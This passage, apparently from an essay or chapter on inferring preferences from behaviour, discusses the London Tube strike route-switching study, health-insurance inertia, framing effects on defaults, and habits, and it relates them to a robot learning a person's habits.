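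The most revealing group is the 6,946 commuters who had used the same two stations every morning before the strike. The researchers counted a commuter as having switched if they made a different journey on the last working day of the data, eight days after the strike. The proportion who had switched was 5.4 percentage points higher among those who had left their usual route during the strike than among those who had not. The comparison matters because some commuters will change their journey for unrelated reasons, and nobody in a group selected for perfect consistency can become more consistent.

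This figure could be too high, because people more willing to change routes may have been more likely both to leave their usual route during the strike and to switch afterwards. Comparing people whose usual stations closed with everyone else avoids this problem and gives 2.6 points. But this estimate is probably too low, because the comparison group includes people who had to find another route when a station where they changed trains closed. Larcom and colleagues think the true effect is nearer 5.4 points, or about one commuter in twenty.

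The switchers are unlikely to have formed a new habit in two days. Many commuters also kept trying different routes after the strike before settling on one. One commuter had always travelled from Richmond to St James's, but both stations closed, so the commuter went from North Sheen to Waterloo instead. The new route was faster and more predictable, and the commuter kept using it.

These commuters had been as consistent as the data could show, yet about one in twenty apparently preferred a route they had not been taking. A learner that treated consistency as a sign of preference would have been most confident about what these commuters preferred.

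However, habit in the psychological sense may not have been the main cause. The Underground map shows the order of the stations but distorts the distances between them. In general, the strike had a stronger effect where the map was more distorted, and people on slower lines were also more likely to change. This suggests that many of the switchers had a stable preference for getting to work quickly but had mistakenly believed that their old route was the best way to do it.

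Larcom and colleagues also asked whether looking for a better route themselves would have been too much trouble for commuters. Those who left their usual route during the strike shortened their later journeys by about 1% relative to other commuters, or 20 seconds on an average journey of 32 minutes. If all of this gain went to the one in twenty who switched, each of them saved nearly seven minutes. The estimate deserves some caution because more than half of the relative gain came from other commuters' journeys becoming slightly longer.

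The researchers valued a saving of 40 seconds a day over four years at about £380. On that estimate, staying with the old route would make sense only if trying another for a day cost a commuter more than £380. The researchers find this implausible and conclude that people experiment too little. Their calculation assumes that commuters could have expected gains as large as those the strike produced, but someone who had already tried two alternatives and disliked both might reasonably have expected less.

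We learn less from the strike about the commuters who went back to their old routes. They may have compared both routes and preferred the old one, or they may have returned to it from habit. Dropping a routine after an interruption is fairly good evidence that a person did not prefer it, but resuming it is weaker evidence that they did.

### Staying with the same insurance

Interruptions like the strike are rare, but a learner can sometimes compare people who have made a choice before with people making it for the first time. Handel (2013), in *Adverse Selection and Inertia in Health Insurance Markets*, did this at a large firm that changed the health insurance it offered its staff. New employees had to choose a plan with no default, while those who had joined a year earlier already had a plan, which was their default when premiums changed.

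In LSE's *Nudging people with better information may actually hurt health insurance markets* (2014), Handel compares new employees with employees who had joined the year before. Each group had about 1,500 people, and the two were almost identical demographically. After the premium for comprehensive insurance rose, the new employees were much less likely to choose it. If the two groups wanted the same things, the difference came from the earlier group already having a plan.

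Handel modeled how people choose insurance, accounting for their health risks, risk aversion, and inertia. He estimated that inertia cost employees an average of $2,032 a year, because they often kept the same plan after a different one had become better for them.

The comparison between the groups requires only that a year at the firm does not change what people want from insurance. This seems plausible, although some employees may have found a doctor they liked and worried about losing them. The dollar figure also requires the model to describe people's health risks and their attitude to risk correctly, because it could count anything it misses as inertia. The figure measures what people gave up by not switching, and some of them may have had a good reason not to switch. Comparing plans takes time, and a busy employee might willingly give up some money to avoid it, though $2,032 every year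 would be a lot.

Inertia of this kind involves no repeated action, but it produces the same record as a habit. An employee who chose a plan once and never thought about it again would have the same entry every year.

### Choices that survive a change of framing

The default plan is an example of what economists call a frame, a feature of a decision that affects what people choose but not what they want. Other examples are the order in which a website lists the options and which ones it highlights. In 2009 Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed inferring preferences only from choices that a person makes consistently across frames. If someone picks the same plan whether or not it is the default, its default status cannot explain the choice.

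Researchers usually see each person choose under only one frame, which makes it hard to learn about the consistent choosers. *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (Goldin and Reck, 2018) shows how to do so anyway. In its example, an internet company wants to use its customers' data for advertising, and 40% of customers allow this when they have to opt in, while 65% allow it when they have to opt out.

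Suppose that the default only pulls people towards itself. The 40% who opted in went against the default, so they would also have shared their data under the other policy. Likewise, the 35% who opted out would have refused under either policy. The remaining 25% follow whatever the default is. We can therefore estimate, without observing any customer twice, that 53% of those who choose consistently (40 out of 75) prefer to share their data.

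This calculation relies on four assumptions:

- The default does not change which option a customer wants.
- The customers under the two policies are alike, as they would be if the company assigned them at random.
- Customers who would choose the same option under both policies prefer that option.
- No customer does the opposite of whatever the default suggests.

Dropping the last assumption widens the range of possible preferences. Suppose 10% of customers distrust the company and always reject its default. Then only 30% would always share, 25% would never share, and 35% would follow the default. If the preferences of customers whose choices change with the default are unknown, between 30% and 75% of all customers could prefer sharing. If nobody rejects defaults, the range is 40% to 65%. The choices don't show what the majority wants in either case.

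Narrowing the range requires a guess about what the people who follow the default want. They may be quite different from the consistent choosers, so the obvious guess, that both groups want the same things, could be wrong. For example, suppose that half the customers are older and half are younger, with the following invented figures.

| | Older | Younger | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share when they have to opt in | 60% | 20% | 40% |
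| Share when they have to opt out | 70% | 60% | 65% |
| Follow the default | 10% | 40% | 25% |
| Consistent choosers who prefer sharing | 67% | 33% | 53% |

Older customers make up half of all customers but 60% of the consistent ones, so the 53% figure gives their views too much weight. If the people in each age group want the same things whether or not they follow the default, the correct figure is the average of 67% and 33%, which is 50%. Goldin and Reck use this kind of adjustment, but it works only for differences that researchers can observe. In their study of a company pension plan, employees' sensitivity to the default was strongly related to whether they preferred to enrol.

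They also suggest changing how sensitive people are to the frame, for instance by giving them less time. Suppose that, when the company hurries its customers, 30% share if they have to opt in and 70% share if they have to opt out. The consistent sharers have then fallen from 40% to 30% and the consistent refusers from 35% to 30%. Two thirds of the 15% who follow the default only when hurried therefore preferred sharing. If hurrying people changes how they decide but not what they prefer, this gives some idea of what easily influenced people want. Hardwick also used time pressure, but to reveal habits rather than preferences.

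A deeper objection is that somebody has to decide what counts as a frame. Goldin and Reck describe a person who chooses hot chocolate in winter and ice cream in summer. If the season were only a frame, this person would be inconsistent and we would learn nothing about what they like. Their behaviour makes sense if the season is part of the choice. We can't tell from the choices alone which description is right, so the decision is one of the normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann say any inference about preferences must start from.

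The same decision arises with the coffee cup. Suppose the person follows the 10 cm line at home but not at a friend's house. A researcher who treats the house as a frame would conclude that the line does not reflect a preference. But the person may like the pattern of the wood on their own table, in which case the house is part of what they are choosing.

People can also choose consistently across frames because of a mistake that no frame corrects. A commuter misled by the Underground map would choose the slower route under every framing, such as whether a travel website listed it first or last. A strike would still show that the commuter preferred a different route.

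### Habits that people would choose to keep

Habits can hide a person's preferences, but people also form habits on purpose. Someone who decides to take the stairs every morning may, within a few months, do it without thinking. The habit still serves the preference that led the person to start.

*Habit and Identity* (2019) proposes that people see a habit as part of who they are when it relates to important goals or values. In one of its studies, people rated 80 everyday activities by how habitual each was and how much it reflected their true self. For each activity, some participants also chose a value that explained why they would do it, while others gave the time of day. The researchers expected the two ratings to be more closely related among people who had thought about values. Such a result would show that thinking about values changes how people see their habits, but not whether the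 values had produced the habits or people had found a flattering explanation for what they already did.

The persistence of a habit does not show whether the person endorses or regrets it. *Demonstrating and disrupting well-learned habits* (2020) describes research on "if-then" plans, in which people decide in advance how to respond to a certain situation. Such a plan disrupted a response that participants had practised in a laboratory for five days, but it did not break unwanted smoking habits. A smoker who wants to stop and a person who is glad to take the stairs may repeat their habits equally consistently.

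Asking people is therefore an obvious way to tell the two apart. It would work well for the smoker but less well for the commuters. Before the strike, many of those who later switched would probably have said they were happy with their route, because they did not know of a better one. A person's approval of a habit is better evidence if they have tried the alternative.

Even when someone sincerely endorses a habit, a robot needs to know why before deciding whether to copy it. The person with the cup might want to keep the 10 cm line because it lets them chat to a guest without watching where they are going. A robot that can watch the whole table gains nothing from this. But if the person follows the line because their grandmother always served coffee that way, they may want the robot to follow it too.
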